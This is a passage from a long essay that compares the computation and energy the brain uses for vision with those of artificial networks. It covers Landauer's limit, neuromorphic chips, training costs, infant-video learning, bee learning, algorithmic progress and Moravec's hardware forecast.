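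A synapse also stores its weight where it uses it. Chips usually keep weights in a separate memory, and moving them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, 64,000 times as much. A signal crossing one synapse takes about 1e-14 joules, according to figures in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016), so the fetch takes as much energy as about 130,000 such signals.

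Convolutional vision networks need less memory traffic because each layer fetches a weight once and uses it across the whole image. The brain can't reuse a synapse this way, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Storing weights where they are used, as synapses do, saves the most energy in a very large network that uses each weight once per step, and much less in a small convolutional network whose weights fit in on-chip memory.

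### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory beside the processing circuits, signalling with spikes, or both. In 2016 Steven Esser and colleagues at IBM reported running vision and speech networks on TrueNorth, a spiking chip, at 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second using 25 to 275 milliwatts. They reported an efficiency of more than 6,000 frames per second per watt, or less than 0.0002 joules per frame. This is about a hundredth of V1's 0.018 joules, but the images were only around 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many pixels.

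NorthPole, a later IBM chip, keeps all its weights on the chip but doesn't use spikes. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported in 2023 that, when running ResNet-50, it processed 25 times as many frames per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable manufacturing technology, with 1/22 of the delay. ResNet-50 is an ordinary network, so the chip saves energy by using less per operation rather than by doing fewer operations.

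Speck, which Man Yao and colleagues described in 2024, puts an event camera and a spiking processor on one chip. It uses 0.42 milliwatts when nothing moves and as little as 0.70 milliwatts on simple visual tasks such as recognising gestures. That is about a tenth of the lowest figure for a retina, but such tasks need much less detail than the retina supplies. None of these results shows a neuromorphic chip matching the accuracy of the large networks that rival people on difficult images, so they are weak evidence of how much energy human-level vision would take.

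### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps of a computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked it out for erasing a bit, which means resetting a memory that could hold 0 or 1 to a known value. Before the reset the memory has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. Its entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, and therefore

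Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, this is 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3e-21 joules. On 20 watts, the brain can erase at most

20 / 3e-21 = 7e21 bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power and temperature could therefore perform at most 9e20 of these operations per second. Real multiplication circuits also erase bits along the way. The most efficient digital design Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 1e19. Modeling every neuron with Beniaguev and colleagues' network would take 2e21 FLOP/s, which is above both maximums.

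The bound limits how many bits the brain can erase, which may not limit the FLOPs needed to imitate it. The brain may not compute with anything like FLOPs, and a step that erases one bit might take many FLOPs to imitate. In principle, a computer can also avoid most erasures by using reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. Carlsmith understood that this would need only modestly more time and memory. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert disagreed, arguing that reusing such a machine requires clearing what it has stored, which cancels the energy saving. He considered Carlsmith's calculation legitimate as a first pass, but thought that a rigorous version would take a large research project, partly because Landauer's formula assumes simpler conditions than those in a living brain.

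Wolpert also expected the bound to be far too high, since a neuron uses elaborate machinery to send a single bit along its axon. Sandberg's figures support this. In one simple model, a network loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second in each of 1e11 neurons, erasing those bits would take 3e-10 watts at the limit, and the brain uses nearly 1e11 times as much. Christiano used chemistry to reach a tighter bound. He was confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much as one FLOP. It uses at most about 2e20 molecules a second, which would cap it at 2e19 FLOP/s. This estimate depends on his judgement of what biology can do rather than on the limit.

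### Whether the brain is near the physical limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and brains, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of what physics allows for a machine of its size. His premise is that Landauer's minimum is too low for practical use, because heat would constantly flip a bit stored with so little energy. Reliable bits need roughly 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, or 1.6e-20 to 1.6e-19 joules.

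Cannell next models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use that energy to pass a bit along. This gives about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, close to what the wires in real chips use. Lennie's figures imply nearly 2e9 metres of axon in the cortex. At 10 bits per second, Cannell's usual rate, that much wire would need about 2 watts. His own total for the brain is about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts for less reliable signals.

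He then treats each synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents numbers by amounts of charge. To be accurate to 8 bits it must average over about 100,000 charged particles, at 0.1 electronvolts each:

100,000 × 1.6e-20 = 1.6e-15 joules.

A real synaptic signal takes about six times that. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and he concludes that a 10-watt brain has little room for improvement. He also attributes the brain's slowness to energy use, since running a thousand times faster would take 10 kilowatts.

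The claim about wires drew the most detailed criticism, much of it after Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize in 2023 for checking the essay. The physicist Steven Byrnes objected to it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) quotes Byrnes's summary, which rejects the tiles because, when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises slowly enough, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it. No tile copies a bit from its neighbour, so there is nothing to erase.

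Another entrant calculated what happens in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. Of 1 watt of signal put in at one end, 0.906 watts turns to heat, and the cable could in theory carry 1.6e11 bits per second:

0.906 / (1.6e11 × 100,000 millimetres) = 6e-17 joules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's lower bound was about 1e-14, and the cable's figure is nearly 200 times lower. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, and wires thin enough to fit may well face practical limits close to his. But those would be engineering limits, whereas he argued that the limits follow from basic physics. Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

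A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) raised a different objection. A signal across a synapse uses some 10,000 molecules of transmitter and thousands of charged atoms, all of which the cell then has to pump back, and the commenter could not see how this could be near the minimum for sending one spike. Cannell replied that the synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that doing so precisely takes many particles. His reply is strong if the synapse needs 8-bit precision. If a few bits are enough, as the studies Carlsmith cites suggest, the minimum is much lower, because the number of particles needed grows exponentially with the number of bits.

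Estimates of the brain's energy efficiency depend heavily on the unit of work. Levy and Calvert compared neurons with the best possible number of bits per joule and found them worse by a factor of 1e8, while Cannell compared synapses with an ideal analogue multiplier and found them worse by a factor of about ten. Both could be right, but neither measured how many bits or multiplications it takes to recognise a chair. Cannell argues that the visual cortex uses efficient circuits, since artificial networks trained on natural images learn filters like those in V1. The resemblance suggests that such filters are useful, but it is weak evidence that V1 applies them with the fewest possible operations. Sandberg notes that an AI might do a mental task at a higher level than the firing of individual neurons, and so might use far less or far more energy than the brain.

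### A hundred steps

People recognise things quickly, considering how slow their neurons are. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. Electrical activity on the scalp differed between the two kinds of photograph about 150 milliseconds after they appeared. A neuron can fire at most about once per millisecond, and Cannell allows 10 milliseconds for a group of neurons to collect a few spikes and pass on a result. The visual system therefore has time for between

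150 / 10 = 15 and 150 / 1 = 150

steps in sequence. The computer scientist Jerome Feldman made this argument in the 1980s, and the usual round figure is a hundred steps. Recognition can take longer than that, as it did for Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects, but for an ordinary scene the answer has to arrive within about a hundred steps.

No program that performs one operation at a time could recognise an animal in a hundred operations, so the brain must perform a great many at once. The number of steps does not determine the total number of operations. A hundred steps of a thousand operations each would total 1e5 operations, while at 1e15 FLOP/s the brain would perform 1.5e14 in the same 150 milliseconds. The number of steps and the total are also only loosely related in artificial networks. ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers as VGG-16 but needs only a quarter as many FLOPs.

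The shortage of time may even force the brain to do extra work. Keeping running totals eliminates most of the operations in an averaging filter, but each total depends on the one before it, so a row of 1,000 pixels takes 1,000 consecutive steps. A chip with a billion clock cycles per second can do that in microseconds. Neurons would need at least a second, so they have to compute all the averages separately and at the same time, which takes more operations in total. The Jetson runs LowFormer-B3 in 33 milliseconds, or tens of millions of clock cycles, so engineers can use sequential methods that would be too slow for neurons.

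## The cost of learning to see

The operation counts for artificial networks so far cover only their use after training. Training takes far more computation, because a network has to process many images before its weights give accurate answers. For each image, the network first runs forward to produce an answer. The training program then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on one image takes about as many operations as running the network three times.

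AlexNet, the classifier from 2012, needs 1.4e9 FLOPs per image. Training it on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, 90 times each, takes

3 × 1.4e9 × 1.28e6 × 90 = 4.8e17 FLOPs

which is close to the 4.7e17 given by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The trained network could classify about 340 million photographs for the same computation.

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a much larger vision transformer from Meta, with 6.7 billion parameters. It learns without labels, mainly by producing matching descriptions of different crops of the same picture. Its designers started with about 17 billion Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion for the main part of the training set. Each training step uses 4,096 images, which the program cuts into 3.7 million patches, and there are a million steps. At six FLOPs per parameter for each patch (two forward and four backward),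 training takes

6 × 6.7e9 × 3.7e6 × 1e6 = 1.5e23 FLOPs.

This leaves out a second copy of the network that supplies the targets, and a later phase of training. Running the trained network on one image of 256 by 256 pixels takes 3.4e12 FLOPs. At ten images a second, it would take almost 140 years to use as much computation as its training did.

Developers do this training once, and every copy of the network benefits. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports adapting DINOv2, the previous version, to recognise British wildlife in 44 minutes. The graphics processor used 0.19 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in nine and a half hours. That figure excludes the original training, without which the adaptation would have used more energy.

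### What a child sees in four years

*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a young child is awake for about ten hours a day, which adds up to 14,600 hours, or 5.3e7 seconds, by age four. The brain also works during sleep, so its operations accumulate over the full four years, or 1.3e8 seconds. The table applies Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for an adult brain and assigns 1% to 10% of the total to the visual cortex.

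| | DINOv3's training | A child's first four years |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.1e9 | 5e8, at ten a second |
| Operations, whole system | 1.5e23 FLOPs | 1e21 to 1e25 FLOPs |
| Operations, visual cortex only | – | 1e19 to 1e24 FLOPs |
| Energy | 125,000 kilowatt-hours, on fully used V100 chips | 700 kilowatt-hours, at 20 watts |

At 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle figure, the child's whole brain would have done almost exactly as much computing as it took to train DINOv3. The agreement means little, since the estimate for the brain could be a hundred times too high or too low. The difference in energy is more certain, though chips newer than the V100 would narrow it.

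The image counts differ by a factor of eight, but they are not directly comparable. A child who spends an hour in a kitchen receives 36,000 images of much the same scene, whereas DINOv3's designers chose its images for variety. On the other hand, the child sees things move, has two eyes, and can pick up a cup and turn it over.

In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, Zarncke used training to make another estimate for the whole brain. He took the 2e23 FLOPs needed to train CoAtNet-7, spread them over 18 years, and scaled up from V1 by neuron count:

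2e23 × (86e9 / 280e6) / 5.7e8 seconds = 1.1e17 FLOP/s.

He states the result as 5e16, about half of what his inputs give. Even the corrected figure is weak evidence about the brain, because it depends heavily on the learning period and the model chosen. Children see well long before they are 18, and using four years instead would raise the figure to 5e17. With AlexNet in place of CoAtNet-7, the original calculation gives only 2.6e11.

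### Whether evolution counts as training

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's eyes, the layout of its visual areas and the rules by which its synapses change, so its brain does not start from random weights. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jesse argues that evolution is the brain's training, so a network's training should be compared with evolution and not with one lifetime. Jesse pairs the language model GPT-3 with a bee, reasoning that they compute at about the same rate. Training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOPs, while Jesse estimates that the evolution of social insects took 1e38 to 1e44. By those figures, evolution used at least 3e14 times as much computation.

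Several commenters thought training corresponds better to what an animal learns during its own life. One proposed multiplying Carlsmith's figures by a billion seconds, or about 31 years, which gives 1e24 FLOPs at his middle estimate. On this view, the genome resembles the code that programmers write before training starts. Another commenter compared evolution to the series of designs from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Evolution would then correspond to the research behind a network, including failed experiments.

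The size of the genome supports the commenters. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. By Moravec's guess of one byte per synapse, the brain stores 100,000 gigabytes, so evolution cannot have set each connection separately. Evolution could still have supplied a good starting design, and Jesse suspects that people need few examples because much of their training data comes from the evolutionary past.

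One commenter objected that counting a single lifetime of learning understates the training that rare skills require, since a country may train tens of thousands of Go players to get one world champion. The commenter accepted that nearly everyone can learn to classify images, so the objection hardly applies to vision.

An estimate of how much computation it took to produce a seeing animal from nothing should include evolution. If the question is instead how efficiently a child learns, evolution should be left out of the total, but any comparison of the number of examples has to account for the child's inherited head start. The operations in all the ancestors' brains are a poor measure of that head start, because each animal passed on only its genes and none of what it had learned.

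### Networks that learn from infants' video

Researchers can test how much vision depends on this head start by training a network from random weights on what a child sees. For a set of recordings called SAYCam, three children wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) gives the total as 472 hours, including 194 from one child, known as S. Those 194 hours are less than 3% of the time S was awake over the two years of recording.

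Some of this work pairs the video with speech to test whether a network can learn what words refer to. Earlier studies relied mostly on hand-made transcripts for one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data and cover all three children. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used another network, X-CLIP, to discard clips whose words and pictures matched too poorly, which left 138 hours in about 181,000 clips. A child has no such filter and has to work out which remarks are about what is in view.

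*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites studies like these as evidence that networks can learn word meanings from everyday video. It also cites Bowers's objection that the training differs too much from a child's learning to support conclusions about children. For example, networks are usually trained on the same data many times in shuffled order. Yang and Ren trained a network on the video only once, with a small memory of earlier frames, and it performed close to one trained in the usual way.

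Aw and colleagues obtained the broadest results so far on vision itself. They used 868 hours of video, roughly three months of waking experience, from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network receives one full frame and 10% of the patches from a second frame a fraction of a second later, and learns to predict the missing patches. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the patches from the second mainly provide information about how things have moved.

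After training, the researchers extract answers by changing an input slightly and comparing the two predictions. To outline a cup, for example, they shift one patch of it and find which other pixels move along with it in the prediction. The network needs no labels or further training for this. The researchers report that it:

- tracked motion in real videos about as well as networks trained with labels for that task, though it did slightly worse on synthetic videos;
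- judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, using a pair of views like those from two eyes;
- outlined objects about as well as several networks trained on labelled images, but not as well as SAM2, which learned from far more labels;
- scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand moves one or two objects.

A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the clips only once and in order of the child's age. A child awake for ten hours a day is awake for 132 hours in less than two weeks. Training the largest version, which has a billion parameters, on one pass through that much video at 30 frames per second would take about 1e20 FLOPs, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train DINOv3.

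These results weaken the case that children must be born with detailed knowledge of objects, but they don't show that the network sees as well as a child. Aw and colleagues compared it with other networks, not with children. It learned no names for things and cannot remember an object that has gone out of sight. The physics tests were also lenient, since a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the first frame was. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* describes a different test, in which a network should predict possible events more accurately than impossible ones. Its title suggests that video alone may not be enough.

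The learning method mattered as much as the data. When the researchers hid equal shares of both frames, the network did substantially worse. V-JEPA2, a leading video network, scored close to 100% on the physics tests after its usual training, but not after training on the infants' video.

### Bees and few examples

Because bees can learn visual categories from very few pictures, *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares them with classifiers designed to do the same. The post, which guicost wrote during an internship at Open Philanthropy, draws on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2004). A bee entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. Over three days and about 80 rewarded visits, the bees learned to choose the picture identical to the sample. The experimenters then tested them with new pictures from the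 same categories, such as landscapes and plant stems. The bees chose the right category about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The artificial classifier scored 72.8% when choosing among five categories after seeing one example of each. The bees' result corresponds to about 55% on a choice of five, by guicost's estimate. The classifier's images were 32 by 32 pixels, while the bees probably saw theirs at about 20 by 20.

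To estimate the bee's computation, guicost used Carlsmith's method with middle values, a million neurons and a billion synapses:

1e9 × 0.3 spikes × 10 FLOPs + 1e6 × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1.3e10 FLOP/s.

About a third of the bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which handle much of its learning and vision. If a choice takes five seconds, the estimate for the bee is 2e10 FLOPs. The classifier needs about 2e7 FLOPs per image, a thousandth as many. The five seconds are a guess, and the ends of Carlsmith's ranges would put the ratio of the bee's FLOPs to the classifier's between about 20 and 90,000.

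The comparison also favours the classifier because classifying is all it does. Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments that bees use their eyes for much more than classifying, and that a bee may recognise the right picture and still fly elsewhere. He guessed that anyone applying the result to more general systems should reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 20. Another commenter objected that the calculation leaves out training. The classifier had learned from many labelled pictures of other categories before the test, whereas nobody had trained the bees to group pictures by category.

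Bees may also save computation by moving, which a classifier tested on fixed pictures cannot do. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) models how bees recognise patterns as they fly past them. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, the bees' movements give their brains clearer signals, so very few cells are enough.

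Artificial systems now usually learn from few examples by starting with a large network already trained on many images. *Mind the (Data) Gap* (2025) reports that a simple classifier added to such a network did better than multimodal language models on difficult wildlife images once it had ten or more labelled examples. Learning the new category takes little computation because most of the learning happened during the earlier training.

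### How much cheaper training has become

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in training by counting the operations that successive methods need to reach a fixed level of performance. For their 2020 estimate, Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1%. They trained later networks to that accuracy, then multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the set. EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass, which gives a 44-fold reduction in training operations between 2012 and 2019.

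The figure is sensitive to small choices, such as when to stop training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. Every network trained on the same 1.28 million photographs, including those that made fewer passes through them.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of many networks, to separate the effects of better algorithms, more computation and more data. They estimated that the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Halving every nine months gives a 650-fold reduction over seven years, while the ends of the interval give 2 million-fold and 10-fold reductions. They found no clear sign that newer algorithms needed fewer images. They also calculated that Hernandez and Brown's rate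 could vary about tenfold with the accuracy chosen as the target, because an old network can reach an easy target with a little more computation but may never reach a hard one.

Progress also depends on the amount of computation available. Suppose two methods start with the same error using the same amount of computation, and each halving of the error takes ten times as much computation with the old method but only five times as much with the new one. The new method is twice as efficient after one halving and 1,024 times as efficient after ten, even though the method itself has not changed.

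Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that something like this explains most of the progress in language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this estimate might be about ten times too high, because newer algorithms also tended to be used with more computation. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small transformer one by one and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. When they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still below 100-fold.

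They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. When they extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOPs, the 2023 value on the trend in training computation for notable models, all the improvements together gave a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Their largest network had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the measured trend would change the result considerably.

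Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model. A series of ever larger transformers with one particular improvement gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size. The same may be true of vision. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature vision transformer did poorly when limited to the amount of computation that a convolutional network had used in 1989.

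The 44-fold reduction means that about 98% of the operations in AlexNet's training were unnecessary for reaching its accuracy. We can't infer from this how much waste remains in EfficientNet-B0, because nobody knows the minimum computation required. Rapid gains also may not continue. The computation needed to run a classifier at about 75% accuracy fell steeply until 2019 and then seems to have stopped falling.

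There is better evidence that networks could learn to see from less experience than that they could do so with less computation. Children learn to see from a few thousand hours of ordinary life, and the infant-video results show that a better learning method can bring a network closer to that. Comparing computation with a child's is inconclusive because the estimates for the brain vary so widely. If a four-year-old's brain has performed 1e21 FLOPs, DINOv3's training used about a hundred times as many, but if the brain has performed 1e25, DINOv3 used far fewer.

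## What the difference between the estimates can show

The compute ratio for a brain region is its mechanistic estimate divided by the FLOP/s of a machine that does a comparable task. V1 has about 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, so its share of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s runs from

0.003 × 1e13 = 3e10 FLOP/s to 0.03 × 1e17 = 3e15 FLOP/s.

The table divides this range by the computation that three systems need. The middle value assumes that V1 makes up 1% of a brain that needs 1e15 FLOP/s. The second row adds up the computation needed by the networks discussed earlier, which handle classification, detection, segmentation and motion in live video.

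| System | FLOP/s | Lowest ratio | Middle ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2, ten images a second | 1e10 | 3 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Four networks on live video | 7e12 | 0.004 | 1.4 | 400 |
| CoAtNet-7, ten images a second | 2.6e13 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 100 |

The ratio could be anywhere from a thousandth to 300,000, so it isn't clear whether V1 does more or less computation than the machine. Most of this range comes from how much computation each spike is assumed to represent and which network is used for the comparison. Better counts of V1's neurons could narrow the range by a factor of ten at most.

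Neuroscientists understand the retina much better, but its ratio is just as unsettled. According to Carlsmith, Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least one multiplication for each of the retina's billion synapses, 12 times a second, or about 1e10 FLOP/s. That is ten times Moravec's figure for detecting edges and motion, but only about 1/800 of what the salamander network would need to predict every ganglion cell's firing. Both comparisons use the same estimate for the retina, so the ratios differ only because the machine has to meet a different standard in each.

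### Why the ratio might be large

V1 may do more than the machine. If so, the ratio should fall as the machine does more of V1's tasks. The middle ratio in the table does fall, from 1,000 for one classifier to 1.4 for four networks together, but the drop is partly artificial because one network could do all four tasks with shared early layers. Recordings support the idea more directly, because they show that V1's neurons also carry signals about an animal's movements and position. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that the traditional view, in which each area of the brain has one simple job, was losing support. A stronger test would be to silence the cells that respond least to images. If the animal still recognised objects normally, those cells would probably be doing something else.

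Another possible explanation is redundancy. Suppose that one neuron signals the brightness of a patch with a typical error of 20%. If different neurons make independent errors, averaging n of them divides the error by √n, so it takes 100 neurons to reduce the error to 2%. A program could store the brightness to that accuracy in one six-bit number, but the mechanistic method counts the spikes of all 100 neurons. The saving would be smaller if neighbouring neurons tend to make the same errors, because averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

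If a model with far fewer variables than V1 has neurons could do V1's work, redundancy would probably explain the difference between the estimates. In some recordings, about ten variables capture most of a local network's activity. This is some evidence of redundancy, though the animals' tasks were simple.

Operations on people give a cruder test. Carlsmith cites Pulsifer and colleagues (2004), who studied 71 patients whose surgeons had removed or disconnected half of the cerebrum to treat severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with scores from before and after surgery. The diseased half may have contributed little before the operation, which weakens this evidence. Losing half the cerebrum also accounts for a factor of only about two, whereas the ratio could be in the thousands.

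The ratio would also be too large if the mechanistic method counts the wrong events, as it does for a computer chip when someone allows one FLOP for every transistor at every clock tick. The best evidence for this would be a short program that does the job of a whole circuit of neurons. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Simulating them with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take

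30 × 1.2 million = 3.6e7 FLOP/s.

A program that only replayed the rhythm, updating 30 outputs a hundred times a second, would need about 3,000 operations per second, 12,000 times fewer. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce similar rhythms. This suggests a program needn't copy the details of each cell. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that those details help the circuit change smoothly between ways of working, and that most models can't reproduce these smooth changes.

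Carlsmith's other example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think chemical and electrical processes in its branches and cell body carry out a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition. A program could do the same in a few steps. These two examples may be unrepresentative, since neuroscientists are likely to work out simple circuits first. Carlsmith thought they might instead have started with circuits near the senses and muscles because the inputs and outputs are easier to measure there.

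A large ratio could also mean that the machine uses a better algorithm. To show this, researchers would need a machine and a brain region doing the same job equally well, and a reliable count of the operations the region uses. They have neither for V1, so the evidence is indirect. Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* that neurons are too slow and imprecise for some methods that are easy for computers. The brain is also made of living cells, has to fit in a skull, and evolved through changes to existing designs. These constraints are reasons to expect some waste, but we can't use them to estimate how much. Artificial networks show that large differences between algorithms are possible, since the computation needed for about 75% accuracy on ImageNet fell 19-fold in four years.

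### Why it might be below one

A ratio can fall below one because the machine wastes computation. If the much smaller CoAtNet-2 is accurate enough for the comparison, the machine needs 1.6e11 FLOP/s and the middle ratio rises from 0.4 to about 60. Finding a smaller network with the same abilities would be the clearest sign that the original was wasteful. Researchers have found such networks for ordinary classification.

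The machine may also do more than V1, since a classifier names objects, which the brain does largely in areas beyond V1. Comparing CoAtNet-7 instead with the whole visual cortex, taken as 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, gives a ratio between 0.004 and 400. This makes a ratio below one less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The mechanistic count may instead be too low. One group of researchers found that spikes inside the dendrites of living animals' neurons were 5 to 10 times as frequent as spikes from the cell body. A neuron that fires once a second might have ten dendritic spikes in that time, but it also receives a thousand or more spikes at its synapses. The extra spikes would add little to the total unless each needed hundreds of FLOPs. Timing could matter more. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, so a simulation of them might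 need 100 times as many steps as one that updates every millisecond. Carlsmith thinks such cases may be too rare to affect the total much.

Several experts told Carlsmith that a neuron's limited inputs and outputs suggest a simple calculation. By his rough estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second. But a small amount of data can require a lot of computation. Factoring one 800-bit number, RSA-240, took about 900 years of processor time, which at 2.1 billion cycles a second is

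900 × 3.2e7 × 2.1e9 = 6e19 clock cycles.

Neurons don't seem to factor large numbers, so the experts may well be right. The factoring example shows only that we can't determine how much a cell computes by counting the bits that enter and leave it.

Finally, the brain may use a better algorithm. To show this, we would need a task that people and machines do equally well, but for which even the smallest successful network needs more operations than the brain does. The brain's count would have to include whatever happens inside its cells. No current comparison meets these conditions. Children's ability to learn to see from limited experience would not establish this, because an algorithm can learn from few examples and still perform many operations on each one.

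### Separating the task from the algorithm

The ratio combines at least three things:

compute ratio = extra work × overcounting × algorithmic gap.

Extra work is how much more computation V1's full job would take than the machine's job, using equally good algorithms. Overcounting is the mechanistic estimate divided by the number of operations the brain's own method needs, and includes both redundancy and counting the wrong events. The algorithmic gap is how many times as many operations the brain's method needs as the machine's would for the same job. Suppose the ratio is 1,000. If V1 does 100 times as much work and the method overcounts tenfold, the two algorithms are equally efficient. But if V1 does 100 times as much work and the method overcounts a hundredfold, then

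1,000 = 100 × 100 × 0.1

and the brain's algorithm is ten times as efficient as the machine's. A large ratio is therefore compatible with a better algorithm in the brain. A more precise ratio wouldn't help, since one number can't determine three unknowns.

Two artificial networks, such as ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3-L, are easier to compare with each other than with V1. They do the same work, apart from any abilities that ImageNet doesn't measure, and researchers count their operations in the same way. Most of the 19-fold difference between them must therefore come from their designs and training. To compare a machine with V1 in this way, researchers would need to have it do all of V1's work and know which of V1's operations matter.

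The choice of task can greatly change the result. Moravec estimated that people can imitate a computer at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. On that task, a brain equivalent to 1e14 instructions per second achieves less than 1e-14 of its apparent capacity. This does not imply that its visual algorithms are equally wasteful.

Moravec avoided part of this problem by rating each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. His estimate of 1e14 is a forecast of what very efficient programs would need, so we can't infer from it how many operations the brain performs or wastes. Carlsmith treated his own estimates from the visual cortex as only weak evidence.

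Paul Christiano thinks the brain's algorithms are excellent for at least some tasks. One argument for this view is that natural selection should favour methods that need few neurons. There are also two reasons to doubt that the brain's algorithms are much better than artificial ones: evolution was limited in what it could build, and artificial networks match people on particular tests after only about a decade of rapid progress. Much of this disagreement is about which tasks to compare.

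Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the whole brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, far more than Carlsmith does. V1's share would then be 3e17 to 3e19 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times what CoAtNet-7 needs. They think an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the work people do, might need much less computation than the brain because it has fewer design constraints, or much more because early versions of a technology tend to be poor. They guess that there is an 80% chance that it would need within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's computation in either direction.

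### Moravec's forecast

Moravec wanted to know when robots could match people. In 1998 he reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their computers cost about $1,000, and he expected that price to buy 1e14 instructions per second in the 2020s. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. His later account, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, dates the $1,000 machine to about 2030.

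That account also shows how Moravec's earlier forecasts depended on money. In 1974 he thought that an Apollo-scale project could connect a million microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and reach the 1e12 operations per second he then thought necessary. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years, with the kind of effort that went into weapons research. Neither project happened. In the mid-1980s he switched to extrapolating prices and predicted 1e13 operations per second for $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030.

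Computing has since become cheap enough to test the forecast:

| Year | Hardware | Price | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech | About $6 million | More than 1e13 |
| 2020 | One V100 | About $10,000 | 1e14 |
| 2025 | One GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers | $999 at launch | 5.6e13 at 32 bits, more than 1e14 at 16 bits |

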